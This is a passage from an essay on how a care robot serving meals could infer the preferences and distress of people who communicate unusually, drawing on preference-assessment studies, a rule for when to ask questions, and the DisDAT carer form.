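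Offering a way to decline is part of the solution. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) describes an assessment of social interactions that used eight short moving pictures as options. Seven showed an interaction, and the eighth led to nothing. The participant first tried each picture to learn what would follow. The dinner robot could do the same with pictures of dishes and a picture of an empty plate.

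People may also choose what they think others want. Someone praised by staff for years for going along with requests might take whichever dish the robot seems to recommend. This learned compliance is hard to detect. In Ramey and colleagues' study, a boy called Seth showed no signs of unhappiness when he had to share toys, although adults had said that sharing upset him. His teachers had been praising him for sharing, and the researchers suggest that the praise had made it less unpleasant. He may instead have learned not to show that he minded. A robot could check for compliance by offering the same two options again in a different order, without comment, to see whether the choice changes.

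Preferences are harder to identify in people who move very little. *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children* (Spevack, Wright and colleagues, 2008) reports on three such children with multiple disabilities. One moved any part of his body more than two centimetres in only 3% of observed intervals. An earlier study cited in the paper identified strong preferences in all five people who moved freely, but in only two of ten who moved little.

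The children seldom or never reached for anything, so Spevack and colleagues presented up to 12 activities one at a time and also counted looking, turning towards the activity and smiling. Counting these smaller responses let them rank the activities for every child. Their teacher, who had worked with the children for three years on average, had also ranked the activities, and her rankings correlated with the children's responses at 0.05, 0.32 and −0.08.

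To test the rankings, the researchers let two of the children press a switch to get their highest- or lowest-ranked activity. One pressed about four times as often for the highest (0.43 times a minute, against 0.10). The other, the boy who moved least, pressed about equally often for both (0.23 and 0.27). His highest-ranked activity was a green torch shone in his face and his lowest was having his hands rubbed. A bright light may draw a child's gaze whether or not he likes it, while a hand rub gives him little to look at. An observer who treats a turn of the head as a choice therefore still needs an expression model.

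### Asking, and knowing when to ask

Many people whose faces others misread can say whether they liked the curry, and others can type, point to symbols or use a device that speaks for them. *The Relationship Between Personal Wellbeing, Choice and NDIS Individualised Planning and Support* (2025) describes a questionnaire in which people with intellectual disabilities use pictures of faces and a scale from 0 to 10 to rate how happy they are with seven areas of life. The questionnaire was adequately reliable and valid with 114 people who had mild to moderate disabilities.

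Some people can say what they want but can't reliably say how they feel. All nine boys in Ramey and colleagues' study could request things with words, pictures or a device. But when a researcher showed them happy, neutral and sad emojis and asked "How do you feel?", none answered consistently. Trevor answered only after unhappy sessions, and chose "happy" all four times. Seth came to dislike the question because it meant playtime was over, and he hit the researcher or ran away when he saw the emojis. These boys could probably have told a robot which snack they wanted, but not how the last one had made them feel. Alexithymia can make questions about feelings hard for articulate adults too.

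According to *Describing the communication of autistic people during experiences of distress* (2026), distress can make communication harder for autistic people, and offering visual aids or simple choices helps. Someone who normally speaks may need to point when they are upset, so the robot should accept both speech and pointing.

Questions are worth some trouble because one answer can provide as much information as many reactions. An answer that is right 95% of the time provides an average of 2.65 nats, about as much as 217 reactions from the calibrated user with the still face. Even an answer that is right 80% of the time provides 0.83 nats, or about 68 reactions. Asking the same question again adds less, because the person may repeat the same mistake.

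Constant questions would be tiresome, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that its best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, c the cost of a question and a the probability that the answer is right. It should ask if:

p × L > c + (1 − a) × L

If a bad dinner is ten times as bad as being asked a question and the user's answers are always right, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10%. If the answers are right 90% of the time, it should ask only when that chance is above 20%. When asking isn't worthwhile or possible, the robot can abstain, leaving its estimate unchanged after an ambiguous reaction. EMPATHIC's network outputs a probability for each possible reward, so its designers could add a rule like this.

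However, the robot estimates p itself, and with the wrong expression model its estimate is too low. After four servings, the uncalibrated robot usually concludes that the user with the still face dislikes the curry, and it calculates its chance of error as less than 5%, so it won't ask. A rule based on uncertainty therefore fails for the user who most needs to be asked. The robot should ask every new user some questions, even when its calculated chance of error is low, and check occasionally afterwards. It could also use the answers for calibration, because each one shows what the user wants at that moment.

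### People who can neither choose nor answer

Even if questions and choices provide much better evidence, a robot shouldn't ignore reactions altogether. Some people can't answer questions or choose reliably, and ignoring their reactions would mean ignoring their distress. Their families and carers already rely on reading individual signs, and often have no other evidence.

In the late 1990s, a team at Northgate Hospital in Northumberland noticed that carers of people with severe communication difficulties were good at identifying distress but had little confidence in this skill. St. Oswald's Hospice explains that this uncertainty made it hard for carers to speak up for the person when someone challenged their observations. At the time, several scales were presented as measuring pain by its outward signs, without evidence that pain had any unique signs.

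The team's *Disability Distress Assessment Tool* (Northumberland Tyne & Wear NHS Trust and St. Oswald's Hospice, 2006), or DisDAT, is a form on which people who know someone well describe how that person looks, sounds and behaves when content and when distressed. The columns for contentment and distress list the same words, so a carer can circle "smile" under distress or "frown" under contentment. Other parts cover skin, posture, habits, sleep and eating. DisDAT warns that sounds "are not always linked to their feelings" and states in capitals that it is not a scoring tool. It records a person's usual behaviour so that carers can notice changes.

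DisDAT is a written form of personal calibration. It needs examples from times when carers already know the person's state, and the Royal College of Nursing advises completing it in advance, while the person is stable. A new nurse can also use it to draw on someone else's years of experience. *The recognition and assessment of pain in people with profound intellectual disabilities* explains that staff have traditionally found this kind of knowledge hard to share.

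Regnard and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding distress in people with severe communication difficulties*, tested DisDAT with adults who had such difficulties. They concluded that it reflected the signs of distress that a range of carers had identified, and found no evidence of signs specific to pain.

This shows that the form captures what carers believe, but not that their beliefs are correct. Comparing carers can reveal guesses peculiar to one of them, but they could all share a mistake. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor*, a 2026 review, points out that people with profound intellectual disabilities can't confirm or dispute what others report about them, so researchers have no basis for calling one group of informants more accurate than another.

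The low correlations between caregivers' rankings and children's choices do not undermine DisDAT, because the rankings test different knowledge. Ranking a mirror above an ice pack tests a caregiver's prior, since they have to predict the child's preference before seeing a reaction. DisDAT relies on the caregiver's expression model, such as knowing that a certain hum means distress. A mother could be poor at guessing whether her son will like an unfamiliar toy and still know at once, when he gets it, that he is upset.

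After recognising distress, carers also need to find its cause. DisDAT includes a checklist of possible causes, and for distress that seems related to eating, it lists swallowing problems, stomach trouble, illness, fear and depression. A robot that saw its user grimace over the curry and only marked the dish as disliked could miss a painful throat. For a user like this, the robot should stop the meal and fetch someone who knows them.
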